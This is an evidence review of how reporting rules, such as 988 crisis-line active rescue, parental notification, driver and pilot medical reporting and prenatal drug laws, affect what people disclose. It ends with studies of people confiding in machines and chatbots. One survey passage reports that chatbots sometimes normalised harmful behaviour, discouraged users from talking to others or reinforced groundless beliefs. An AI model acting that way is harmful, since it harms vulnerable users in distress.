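Counsellors must ask everyone whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. If either answer is yes, the counsellor assesses the person's desire to die, intent, capability, and what might hold them back, then tries to agree on a safety plan with them. If someone at imminent risk still can't or won't act to protect themselves, or has already begun an attempt, the counsellor must contact emergency services "as a last resort".

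988 counsellors cannot see a caller's exact location, but in rare cases they can ask a 911 dispatcher to find it, as CBS News explains in *Will 988 call the police?* Police officers, paramedics or a mobile crisis team may then arrive, depending on what is available in the area.

The best figures come from Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* Drapeau directs research at Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the network. The main data cover calls from October 2019 to September 2023, mostly before the line switched to its three-digit number:

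| | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| All calls at reporting centres | 1,968,317 | 100% |
| Counsellor judged the risk imminent | 66,209 | 3.4% |
| Emergency services sent with consent | 16,779 | 0.9% |
| Emergency services sent without consent | 16,402 | 0.8% |
| Emergency services sent but could not find the person | 5,578 | 0.3% |

A caller's chance of an involuntary rescue is less than one in a hundred overall, but about one in four if the counsellor judges them to be at imminent risk. The second number matters much more to someone deciding whether to admit to having a plan, and the Lifeline's usual reassurance, that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services, leaves it out. An older study by Gould and colleagues (2016) found almost the same rate, with counsellors sending emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6% of 491 imminent-risk calls at eight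 centres.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) reports more than 15 million calls since the lifeline's launch in July 2022. Even at a rate of 0.8%, that many calls would mean roughly 125,000 involuntary rescues.

Drapeau's figures come only from centres that chose to report, which numbered at most 92 and only 20 by the end. Centres may also differ greatly, and a caller cannot know which kind will answer. Among four that supplied data for 2007, the share of calls leading to a rescue ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

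Leigh, Latty and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Problem With 988* that the true rate is probably much higher than 2%. They cite a survey in which 21 states reported police dispatch rates averaging 3.6% of crisis calls, with a high of 17.3%. But the survey included lines outside the 988 network, and half of the states reported 2.0% or less, so it doesn't show that the Lifeline's own figure is wrong. Their complaint about secrecy is stronger. They twice filed freedom-of-information requests with the federal agency that oversees 988, and the partial reply they eventually got contained nothing on emergency interventions. CBS News notes that even Drapeau's data don't show how many involuntary rescues involved the police.

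Crisis lines adopted these rules partly because counsellors had been doing too little. Mishara and colleagues (2007) listened in on calls to US crisis centres in 2003 and 2004. In 33 of the calls a suicide attempt was under way, and emergency services went to only six. Drapeau writes that this weak response led to the Lifeline's guidelines on imminent risk.

### Who is afraid of calling

Many more people fear that a crisis call will lead to police or hospital than will ever experience either. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most U.S. Adults Remain Unaware of 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2023), a national survey of 5,052 adults, 41% worried that calling 988 would bring the police and 40% that they would have to go to hospital. These figures were 56% and 55% among people with mental health issues, and 55% and 50% among LGBT+ people. Yet about seven in ten of all respondents said they were at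 least somewhat likely to use the line if they or someone they knew needed it, so a good many people must have had these worries and still been willing to use it.

Surveys don't show that people of colour are less willing to call for help, although police encounters during mental health crises have harmed them more. For *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*, Ueda, Heflin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,894 adults aged 18 to 50, 77% of them non-White. About half feared that the police would come (49.6%), and similar shares feared being forced to go to hospital (47.7%) or getting a bill (50.3%). Black respondents were about as likely as White respondents to have some concern about 988 (85.4% against 85.8%), and a slightly larger share said they would use it (74.0% against 69.4%).

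*Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a survey of 3,531 Californians. Among respondents, 81.3% of Black adults and 77.2% of LGBT+ adults said they were likely to contact 988, compared with 71.5% of all adults. Perhaps people with the most reason to fear the police see 988 as safer than 911. Ueda and colleagues found that Black respondents were also more likely than White respondents to say they would call 911 if a loved one were in crisis, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of police generally keeps Black Americans from calling for help.

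In Ueda and colleagues' survey, 58.1% of people who had thought about killing themselves in the past year said they would use 988, compared with 73.8% of other respondents. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups. Of the suicidal respondents, 95.3% had at least one concern about the line. These results could reflect a chilling effect among the people the line is meant to help, but some may have called before and found it useless, and others may not want anyone to stop them.

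People's stated willingness to call a crisis line may not predict whether they call. Aubel and colleagues describe a 2023 survey by Purtle and colleagues in which 22% of people in serious distress said they were "very likely" to use 988, compared with 26% of people in no distress. Yet 6% of the distressed group had already used it for themselves, against 0.2% of those in no distress. People in no distress had little reason to call, but the survey shows that a group can sound more reluctant than others and still make up most of the callers.

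Fear of police and hospital seems to be strongest among transgender people. In Nath and colleagues' survey, 46% of transgender boys and men who had gone without counselling gave this fear as a reason, compared with 31% of everyone who had gone without. But transgender boys and men were also the most likely of any gender group to have received the counselling they wanted (54%), so the fear can be common in a group without keeping most of its members from counselling.

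Leigh and colleagues gathered 210 survey responses and 26 interviews from people who had been through mental health crises. Some said they avoided crisis lines because of active rescue. Others called but watched what they said, and one described the safety questions as a "gate" that a caller must pass to get help. A participant with constant suicidal thoughts calls to stop them from becoming dangerous, but found that counsellors reacted to the word "suicide" as though the thoughts were already dangerous. The report's funders include Trans Lifeline, a crisis line that opposes active rescue, and Leigh and colleagues want the practice to end. The interviews are good evidence that some callers censor themselves, but they can't show how many do.

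Some people want a crisis line to send help. Aubel and colleagues asked 250 Californians what would matter in deciding whether to contact 988. About 71% said it was very important that mental health professionals would come if there was an imminent risk, and 62% that the person in crisis would not go to jail. A guarantee against forced hospital care mattered less, and 18.4% called it not at all important, the second-highest share among the ten items. Most of these people were probably not suicidal, and the question also covered calls about somebody else, for whom it is easier to accept hospital care than for oneself.

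### What past patients say

Aftab, LaGrotta and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance*, surveyed 62 current or recent psychiatric inpatients in the Cleveland area. Of the 56 who answered a question about telling their outpatient psychiatric provider about thoughts of harming themselves, 20 said they had become less likely to do so, 20 said they had become more likely, and 16 said they had not changed.

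Oddly, patients brought to hospital by police more often said they had become *more* likely to disclose such thoughts. Only 17 people were in that group, and the researchers tested many associations, so the result may be due to chance. The survey also probably missed the angriest patients. About 82% of respondents had wanted or agreed to their admission, most had a good relationship with their provider, and only 6% of those leaving the inpatient unit filled in the form. Even among these fairly contented respondents, a third had become more guarded about self-harm.

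Earlier studies summarised by Aftab and colleagues had conflicting results. In one, people who had been hospitalised involuntarily were more reluctant to seek outpatient treatment because they feared coercion. Several others found no link between coercion in hospital and what patients did afterwards, including whether they kept using services.

The 988 Lifeline (2024) warns that the trauma and shame of an involuntary intervention can deter people from seeking help again. Some people do call again after one. Goldman, Elser and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic and Clinical Characteristics of Mental Health Crisis Line Callers*, studied 3,538 calls from 3,132 people that Georgia's crisis line had transferred to 911 for an active rescue. About 400 of the calls therefore came from someone whose call the line had already transferred at least once. It is unknown how many of the others needed help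 again and chose not to call.

### Lines that rule out active rescue

Trans Lifeline does not send emergency services to a caller in danger unless the caller asks for them. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* lists exceptions for a credible threat to another person and for laws on child abuse. A caller can therefore say she has taken pills and still decide whether an ambulance comes.

Comparing Trans Lifeline with 988 could show whether people disclose more when they have no rescue to fear, but no published study seems to have done this. The results would be hard to interpret because all of Trans Lifeline's operators are transgender, and some callers would choose it for that reason regardless of its rescue policy. Nath and colleagues cite a study in which nearly half of the callers to a crisis line for LGBTQ+ youth said they would not have contacted a line that was not for LGBTQ+ people.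 If Trans Lifeline's callers were franker about suicide, either the policy or the operators could explain it. There are also few such lines to compare. Every centre in the 988 network must use active rescue when its policy calls for it, and a line that refuses cannot get 988 funding.

No study seems to link people's awareness of active rescue to the number of calls, either. Total contacts with 988 grew by 11.5% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but this is weak evidence about deterrence because the line is still new to many people. In April 2023, only 13% of US adults had heard of 988 and knew what it was for. As more people learn that the line exists, contacts can keep rising even if everyone who learns about active rescue stops calling. Leigh and colleagues complain that 988's advertising calls the service confidential without mentioning that it may send help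 the caller didn't ask for. If so, many callers don't know about the policy and it cannot deter them, though it may shock them when help arrives.

### Do people disclose more when the fear is removed?

The closest thing to a test compares what the same people disclose in different settings. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, in Psychiatric News, describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Obegi, who discussed the findings with the magazine, concluded that "the problem is us" when people deny to a clinician what they have put in writing.

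Fear of consequences could explain the gap, since an interviewer can send an ambulance. But admitting suicidal thoughts aloud is also more embarrassing, and the thoughts can pass within hours, as several of Richards and colleagues' patients described. Because the setting, the listener and the time all differ, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from fear.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Are you having thoughts of suicide?*, Hom, Stanley and colleagues surveyed 306 students who had been suicidal at some point, 63.1% of whom said someone had asked them about it. Mental health professionals were among the people they had answered most accurately. If fear of hospital were the main reason for lying, we would expect students to lie most to the people who can hospitalize them. But students who see a professional have usually decided that they want help, and those with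 the greatest fear may never have made an appointment.

Some therapists already try to reduce the fear. The clinicians in *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* tell clients that suicidal thoughts alone do not lead to hospital, and promise to discuss any recommendation to go there so that it does not come as a surprise. Blanchard and Farber recommend explaining clearly what triggers hospitalization. Neither study measured whether clients disclose more after hearing such an explanation.

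A better test would repeat the experiments on limits of confidentiality with suicidal clients and give some of them a real say over what happens next. No such trial appears to exist. It would need to record how serious each disclosure was, because explaining the limits may reassure some clients and deter others. A client with passing thoughts of suicide learns that she can mention them safely, but one who has a plan and a bottle of pills may learn that the therapist would send someone like him to hospital. More clients might then disclose suicidal thoughts while fewer disclosed plans.

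## Does the same effect appear elsewhere in medicine?

Fear of being reported seems to affect what people tell doctors in several other settings. Teenagers worry that their parents will find out, pilots worry about their careers, and pregnant women who use drugs worry about arrest. A randomised trial with teenagers found a modest effect. Surveys of teenagers and pilots found much larger effects, but they rely on what people say they would do or remember doing. For drivers, researchers measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of a reporting rule in the same patients.

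### Teenagers and their parents

For *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 teenagers to hear one of three versions of a recorded visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or did not mention confidentiality. The participants made up 92% of the pupils in compulsory classes at three suburban high schools in California, so they probably included many whom a study run at a clinic would have missed. After listening, they answered an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would go back.

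Hearing either promise raised the share of teenagers willing to talk about sexuality, drug use and mental health from 39% to 46.5%, so more than half were still unwilling. It raised the share willing to return from 53% to 67%.

The exceptions did put some pupils off. Of those promised unconditional confidentiality, 72% would have returned to the doctor, compared with 62% of those told there were limits. But a doctor in a state with mandatory reporting can't honestly promise a child unconditional confidentiality. The realistic alternative to explaining the limits is to say nothing about confidentiality, and only 53% of pupils who were told nothing would have returned. The nine-point gap between those two groups could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that explaining the limits does harm. Many teenagers never get an explanation. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment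 of minors, cites a study in which most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider.

The pupils were only predicting how they would behave with an imaginary doctor, though.

Reddy and colleagues (2002) studied a harsher rule in *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health*. Legislators in ten US states and in Congress had recently proposed to stop teenagers from getting prescription contraceptives without involving their parents. The researchers surveyed girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. According to the Feminist Majority Foundation's summary of the 950 responses, 59% of the girls said that if the clinics had to notify their parents, they would stop using some or all sexual health services, or would delay testing or treatment for HIV and other infections, while 99% said they would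 continue having sex.

The 59% includes both girls who would never come back and girls who would postpone a test. It is also a share of girls who had already chosen a confidential clinic, some presumably because it was confidential.

A survey of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states suggested a weaker effect. MDedge reports that if the clinic had to notify their parents, most would either keep using it or switch to over-the-counter contraceptives such as condoms. About 60% said their parents already knew they went there. Parental notification, whether by a clinic or a chatbot, is less likely to deter a teenager whose parents already know. The researchers still expected a notification law to increase pregnancies and infections, because condoms are a poor replacement for a clinic's services.

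*Unveiling Realities*, a study of young adults in Bangalore, cites US data from 2016 in which young women who worried about their parents finding out were less likely to have received sexual or reproductive care. The worry may have deterred them from seeking care, but young women with strict parents may also have less sex and need less care.

Some patients may take a private concern to a different doctor, or tell nobody. *Confidentiality in health care* (1993) surveyed high school students. Among those with a regular source of care, 86% said they would go to their regular doctor with a physical illness, but only 57% would go there with questions they wanted to keep private about pregnancy, AIDS or drugs.

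### Drivers whose doctors report them

Doctors in Ontario must warn patients whose medical condition may make driving dangerous and report them to the licensing authority. Redelmeier and colleagues (2012) followed 100,075 adults who received such a warning, for conditions including epilepsy, dementia, alcoholism and sleep disorders. They compared emergency department visits in the three years before the warning with those in the year after. *Physician Warnings in Psychiatry and the Risk of Road Trauma* (Lustig and colleagues, 2016) used a similar method for 23,145 patients with psychiatric or substance use disorders.

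| Events per 1,000 patients a year | Before the warning | After the warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All warned patients** | | | |
| Emergency visits after crashing as the driver | 4.76 | 2.73 | −2.03 |
| Emergency visits for depression | 19.15 | 23.91 | +4.76 |
| **Psychiatric patients** | | | |
| Emergency visits after crashing as the driver | 11.78 | 8.17 | −3.61 |
| Psychiatric hospital admissions | 147 | 289 | +142 |

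For the patients Redelmeier and colleagues followed, this works out to about 200 fewer crashes a year and about 480 more emergency visits for depression. Patients also went back less often to the doctor who had warned them, making about 0.66 fewer return visits each than in the previous year, or roughly 66,000 fewer in all, according to DynaMed's *Physicians' Warnings to Unfit Drivers May Reduce Emergency Department Visits for Accidents*.

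The warnings probably did prevent crashes. Reuters' *Warnings to at-risk drivers reduce vehicle crashes* reports that the warnings had no effect on emergency visits after accidents when the patient was not driving. This suggests that patients drove less or drove more carefully, though the researchers had no data on how much anyone drove. Only 10% to 30% of patients reported lost their licence, so some of the others seem to have changed their habits too.

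It is harder to tell how much of the loss came from damaged trust. Someone who stops driving may become depressed because they can no longer visit friends. They may see their doctor less because they are angry or because they cannot get to the surgery. They may also have seen the doctor unusually often in the year before the warning, when their condition was getting worse, so their visits would have fallen somewhat anyway. Neither study recorded what patients told their doctors.

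Lustig and colleagues excluded the year immediately before the warning from their baseline because patients are often deteriorating then. The crash rate in that year was about 28 per 1,000, more than double the earlier rate. If they had used that year as the baseline, the warnings would have appeared to cut crashes by 71% instead of 31%.

The same deterioration may explain many of the extra hospital admissions, since a patient ill enough to get a warning may soon have needed hospital care anyway. The researchers suggest that some patients may also have withdrawn from care after their doctor reported them, and then relapsed. There were about 39 extra admissions for each crash avoided. Even if the warnings caused only a tenth of those admissions, that would be about four for each crash avoided. This doesn't settle whether the rule is worthwhile, because a crash can kill a stranger, while a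 hospital admission may help the patient.

These studies also leave out people who hid a seizure or a blackout so that their doctor would have nothing to report. MedLink Neurology's *Driving and epilepsy* notes that patients may lie to keep their licences. It cites a survey that found no significant difference in accidents among people with epilepsy between a Canadian province with mandatory reporting and one without. A warning could make the patients who receive it safer while the law leads others to hide their seizures. But the law may also have had little effect because doctors rarely follow it. Lustig and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors report fewer than 5% of eligible patients.

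### Pilots who avoid doctors

A pilot who tells a doctor about depression can lose the right to work. US pilots need a medical certificate, which they get through an aviation medical examiner, and they must disclose their conditions and medications to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 US pilots about avoiding health care. The Air Line Pilots Association's article *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023) reports that 56.1% had avoided health care at some time, mainly because they feared losing their certificate, and that 26.8% had misrepresented or withheld information when they did seek care. The two groups can overlap. Practical Neurology's *Airline pilots may hide medical problems according to new research study* adds that 7% had not disclosed a prescription medicine.

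The researchers recruited pilots through social media advertisements and US Air Force clinics, and pilots with a grievance against the medical system may have been more willing to respond. The 56.1% figure covers a pilot's whole past, so it would include someone who skipped a single appointment ten years ago.

Military pilots reported more concealment. Of the 264 pilots in *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots*, 72% had avoided care and 42.5% had withheld information at a medical screening. A third had flown with a new symptom they thought needed a doctor's attention. More than half had sought medical care informally, a form of displacement that gets a pilot some advice without putting the problem on record.

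*Healthcare related aversion and care seeking patterns of female aviators* (2021) surveyed 154 female pilots and 131 other women in the United States. Of the pilots, 83.7% had felt averse to seeking health care, compared with 27.5% of the other women. Because many people who aren't pilots also avoid doctors, the difference of 56 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of certification than the 83.7%, although the two groups may differ in other ways, such as age or income.

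Pilots exaggerate the risk of losing their careers for good, but they have good reason to fear months without work. *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals* (Ryan, 2026) quotes an FAA figure that only about 0.1% of applicants who disclose any health issue, not just a mental health issue, are ultimately denied a certificate. An expert panel convened by the FAA found that about 20% of pilots and air traffic controllers who report a mental health issue are initially disqualified (Reuters, *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health*, 2026). Getting approval to use an antidepressant can take more than a year.

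Official reassurance has failed to persuade many pilots. *Understanding Pilots' Perceptions of Mental Health Issues* reports interviews with 21 US airline pilots, all of whom believed that reporting any mental health issue could threaten their licence, whatever the FAA or their company said. One had told a company counselling programme about depression after their mother died. The programme arranged time off, and the pilot was grateful but still wondered whether the FAA would one day find out.

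*Mental health of airline pilots in France* surveyed 1,220 pilots and found that 28.3% did not want to tell their examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate. 54.0% said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their careers. Nearly half did not say they would, even with that guarantee, which no regulator could offer to everyone because some illnesses make flying dangerous.

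Concealment can also be fatal. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that pilots' unreported health issues contributed to at least 5% of fatal US general aviation accidents in 2015. General aviation is mostly private flying, so the figure doesn't apply to airlines. It also can't show whether strict certification causes more deaths than it prevents, because nobody can count the crashes avoided by keeping unfit pilots on the ground.

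The FAA and Congress are now trying to reduce the burden on pilots who disclose mental health conditions. Since July 2026, examiners have been able to renew the certificates of some pilots with anxiety or depression after the FAA has approved them once. Ryan reports that the FAA also stopped requiring a report from the chief pilot for most antidepressant applications. In September the Senate unanimously passed two bills, one to speed up medical approvals and the other to produce a clear list of permitted medicines (Daleo, 2026, *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation*). If the old process deterred pilots from disclosing depression, more of them should report it over the next few years, but the changes are too recent to tell.

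### Pregnant women who use drugs

Some US states treat drug use during pregnancy as child abuse, and some prosecutors have brought criminal charges. A urine test at a prenatal appointment may start such a case. *Complex Calculations* (Roberts and Pies, 2011), an interview study in California, found that fear of a report to child protection services was one reason women who used drugs avoided prenatal care. Other reasons included fear of learning that they had harmed the baby and problems with transport and insurance.

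From 2014 to 2016, Tennessee prosecutors could charge a woman with assault if her narcotics use during pregnancy harmed her child. In *State-Created Fetal Harm*, Boone and McMichael (2021) linked the law to additional fetal and infant deaths and argued that it had frightened women away from care. Because the law applied in only one state and only briefly, another change in Tennessee at the time could account for part of the result.

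*Association of Punitive and Reporting State Policies Related to Substance Use in Pregnancy* (Faherty et al., 2019) examined about 4.6 million births in eight states, comparing how often newborns had withdrawal symptoms from drugs taken during pregnancy before and after states passed laws on the issue. After a state adopted a punitive policy, the odds of newborn withdrawal rose by about a quarter in the first full year and by about a third later. Policies that required health workers to report drug use, without a punitive policy, had no detectable association with newborn withdrawal, perhaps because women fear punishment much more than being reported.

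But withdrawal in newborns is an awkward measure of whether women avoided care. A baby can have withdrawal symptoms because its mother took methadone, a standard treatment for opioid addiction, as her doctor advised. More diagnoses could mean that more women were using drugs without help, that more were getting treatment, or that hospitals were checking more carefully. States may also have passed punitive laws because opioid use was already rising. The study adds reason to suspect that punishment backfires, but it didn't count prenatal visits.

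### Does secrecy bring people into addiction treatment?

By contrast, US federal rules known as 42 CFR Part 2 restrict what federally assisted addiction treatment programmes can reveal about their patients, including the fact that someone is a patient. *Confidentiality protections versus collaborative care in the treatment of substance use disorders* (Manuel, Newville and colleagues, 2013) describes the rules' purpose as stopping the police from using treatment records to arrest patients. Congress reasoned that fear of exposure "will discourage thousands from seeking the treatment they must have".

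The rules let a programme share information in a medical emergency and report suspected child abuse, though the report must not reveal that the person is in addiction treatment. In the version Manuel and colleagues describe, patients had to give written consent for every other disclosure. HHS relaxed this in 2024, and one consent can now cover all future sharing for treatment, payment and the running of health services. Investigators still need a patient's consent or a court order to use the records against that patient.

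Secrecy can itself be dangerous, because a doctor who doesn't know that a patient takes methadone may prescribe something that interacts badly with it. Manuel and colleagues cite a study in which 59% of methadone patients also had a prescription for a medicine with a potentially harmful interaction, and 19% had three or more. The study doesn't show that confidentiality caused these prescriptions, since some doctors may have known about the methadone and accepted the risk.

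There is little evidence that the protection achieves what Congress wanted. Manuel and colleagues cite a national survey in which 15% of adults said they would hide information from a doctor who shared it through electronic records, and another 33% said they might. The survey again measured intentions, and its respondents were from the general public. No study seems to have shown that Part 2 increased the number of people entering treatment. Such a study would be hard to do because the rules have applied nationwide since the 1970s, so there is no state without them to use as a comparison.

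Patients may not know when the rules protect them, either. A man is unlikely to know, for example, that Part 2 covers the record if he tells an addiction counsellor at a federally assisted clinic that he drinks too much, but usually doesn't if he tells an emergency doctor who is stitching up his head.

### Intentions compared with behaviour

Researchers have used such different measures that the sizes of these effects are hard to compare:

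| People | What researchers measured | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California pupils | Willing to disclose sensitive information, with a promise of confidentiality or without | Intentions, randomised | 46.5% against 39% |
| California pupils | Willing to return, with a promise or without | Intentions, randomised | 67% against 53% |
| Girls at Wisconsin clinics | Would stop or delay some care if parents had to be told | Intentions, no comparison group | 59% |
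| French airline pilots | Did not want to tell their examiner about psychological symptoms | Intentions, no comparison group | 28.3% |
| US pilots | Had ever avoided care | Recalled behaviour | 56.1% |
| Warned drivers in Ontario | Return visits to the doctor who warned them | Records | 0.66 fewer per patient |
| Abusers at the Maryland clinic | Referred themselves for treatment | Records | About 7 a year, then none |

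The 59% in Wisconsin is about eight times the 7.5-point difference in willingness to disclose in California. Part of that gap probably comes from asking people directly how they would react to a rule they dislike, which invites them to protest. But the Wisconsin girls also had to imagine something much worse, a clinic that would definitely contact their parents, while the California pupils who heard no promise of confidentiality had only a doctor who didn't mention it.

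Observed behaviour doesn't always show a smaller effect than stated intentions do. The sharpest fall is in the records of the Maryland clinic, where patients knew about the law and faced prison. Averages can also hide a severe effect on a few people. The average drop of 0.66 visits in Ontario could mean that two thirds of patients skipped one appointment, which would hardly matter, or that a tenth of them, who used to come six or seven times a year, stopped coming.

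A survey answer would be more useful if we knew how often people act on it. To find out, a study would have to ask people what they would do under a new rule, then follow the same people after it took effect. None of these studies did that, so any discount we applied to the 59% would be a guess.

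## Do people disclose more to a machine, and does knowing it is monitored change that?

People seem to speak somewhat more freely to a machine when they believe nobody is listening. Most of the evidence concerns fear of being judged rather than fear of being reported. Studies of Wikipedia and Google suggest that news of surveillance makes some people more careful online. None of this research measured how much less a suicidal or violent person tells a chatbot after learning that its maker might call the police.

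### An interviewer with nobody behind the screen

In 1973, Greist and colleagues found that patients answered questions about suicide more honestly when a computer asked them. Weisband and Kiesler pooled later studies in 1996 and found that people disclosed more to computers than through traditional methods, especially about anything illegal or shameful. When a computer replaces a human interviewer, nobody else is in the room and nobody seems to be following the answers. *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, tested separately whether people disclose more when they think nobody is following their answers.

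Researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken interview with an animated character. The character began with easy questions, such as where the participant came from, and then asked about sleep and other symptoms. The experimenter told some participants that artificial intelligence controlled the character, and told others that it was a puppet and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. The researchers assigned these explanations at random, regardless of whether a person or a program actually controlled the character.

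Participants who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid that the interviewer would think badly of them, averaging 16.5 on a questionnaire compared with 18.6 for the others. They also made slightly less effort to look good. Neither result depended on who actually ran the character. One participant who had heard about the colleague complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

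The effect on fear was probably about half the published size. Gratch and colleagues report 0.75 standard deviations, but their test result (F = 4.90, with 130 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.4. With an effect of that size, a random participant who believed a human was listening would be more fearful than a random participant from the other group about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The researchers also excluded more than a third of the participants, including everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked who controlled the character. This left out people who didn't believe what they were told, and real users can also disbelieve what a company tells them about monitoring.

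Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaires measured fear, not disclosure. USC Today, the University of Southern California's news site, reported that people were "more honest about their symptoms" when they thought no human was observing. The journal article behind that report, led by Lucas, used more than questionnaires. Observers rated people who believed they were talking to a computer as more willing to disclose, and those people also showed more intense sadness. But the researchers could not check whether anyone's answers were true, so "more open" would be a safer description than "more honest".

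Participants in this experiment also had no reason to think that an answer about their sleep could bring the police, and the experimenter promised both groups anonymity. The result therefore concerns embarrassment. An AI company may report a user and often knows whose account it is reading, so awareness of monitoring could have a much larger effect on someone with something dangerous to disclose.

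A reviewer at an AI company, however, reads a conversation later, if at all. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey technique in which respondents write down an answer and seal it in an envelope so the interviewer doesn't see it. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will eventually read it. A reviewer who may look at a chat in a few hours might likewise inhibit people less than a listener in the next room.

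Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing the fear of consequences in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, a later study of US service members who had just returned from Afghanistan. The service members reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than on the official health form, which goes on their military record. They also reported more to the interviewer than on an anonymous version of the form, so the record was not the only thing discouraging disclosure. In a second, larger sample, participants again reported more to the interviewer than on the anonymous form, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

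These interviewers had faces and voices, while most people type to ChatGPT, and this difference may matter over time. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis in which patients who kept talking to a virtual human became more concerned with giving acceptable answers, while those using a text-based system became less concerned.

### Why people take their distress to a chatbot

Varadarajan and colleagues' survey gives the fullest account of why people with serious mental health problems confide in AI. The researchers first found 2,008 Reddit posts that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress. They read 230 closely and used them to write the survey questions. They then recruited 202 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Just over half (51.5%) had wished they were dead or thought about killing themselves in the past year, and 10.4% had stayed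 in a psychiatric hospital.

| Reason for turning to AI instead of a person | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Feared judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the problem serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen after telling a professional | 21.3% |

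Respondents could choose several reasons and then named the most important one. For 49.0% it was concern about other people, such as being a burden, and for 18.8% it was a barrier such as cost. Only 5.9%, or about 12 people, named distrust or fear of the care system. Fear of professionals is part of AI's appeal for about a fifth of these users but is seldom the main reason.

A reporting policy could still matter to people other than those 12. Someone who confides in ChatGPT to avoid worrying her mother has good reason to dread an alert to her mother, even if she has never thought about the police. In the sample, 62.4% wanted to avoid being a burden, but only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so some people had this concern even though they had someone to turn to.

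AI was the only support that 16.3% of respondents used, and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. If a policy scared them away from chatbots, they might tell nobody. Varadarajan and colleagues could not determine whether AI had replaced other support for these people or filled a gap where they had no other support.

About three quarters of respondents (74.8%) found their conversations helpful or relieving often or very often. Of the 107 who considered it very important that AI help them stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 61% said it usually did. But 54.0% of respondents said a chatbot had at some time made a harmful behaviour seem normal, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced a groundless belief. This had happened to 19 of the 21 who had recently been in a psychiatric hospital. If a policy made people confide less in chatbots, they would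 therefore miss some good support but also avoid some bad responses.

The respondents at highest risk were the least keen on escalation, but the preference score is hard to interpret. It combines support for giving out crisis-line numbers with support for connecting the user to a human, so a low score may partly reflect irritation with standard phone numbers. None of the choices mentioned the police or a report made without the user's knowledge.

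The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show that becoming suicidal makes people want escalation less. An unpleasant hospital stay, for example, could leave someone both at higher risk and wary of being handed over to a stranger. Respondents ranked answers to an imagined message, and may want something else in a real emergency. The sample also left out people who avoid chatbots because they distrust the companies. It was 77% White and consisted of English-speaking Americans who take online surveys, so its percentages are a poor guide to how common these attitudes are among ChatGPT's users worldwide.

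People in studies that don't specifically recruit AI users seem less keen on AI. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would go for help if they had suicidal thoughts. On average, they were less inclined to turn to chatbots than to friends and family or professionals. Those who would use a chatbot also tended to be willing to use anonymous online sources. After the researchers adjusted for people's general willingness to seek help, those who were more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to approach friends.

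These associations are tentative because the study had only 58 participants, and they concern intentions. They don't contradict the experiments with virtual interviewers, in which participants were already talking to a machine and researchers varied what participants believed about it. The associations suggest that most people would not disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot first. A smaller group may still prefer a chatbot because it feels anonymous, and that group would have the most to lose from a reporting policy.

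### How many people tell chatbots about suicide

In autumn 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have a conversation in any given week that contains explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts this at more than 1.35 million people a week, based on 900 million users. OpenAI now claims more than a billion users, so if the rate has stayed the same, the figure is above 1.5 million.

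If a policy stopped even 3% of these users from disclosing, as in the invented example at the start, about 45,000 fewer people would disclose each week. But the estimate can't show whether people disclose more to ChatGPT than to other people, because nobody knows how many users had suicidal plans that week and didn't mention them.

Independent counts of mental health conversations depend heavily on the definition used. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. A real person sought help with a psychological problem in 1,317 of them (0.21%), while 30,394 (4.90%), 23 times as many, touched on mental health in any way.

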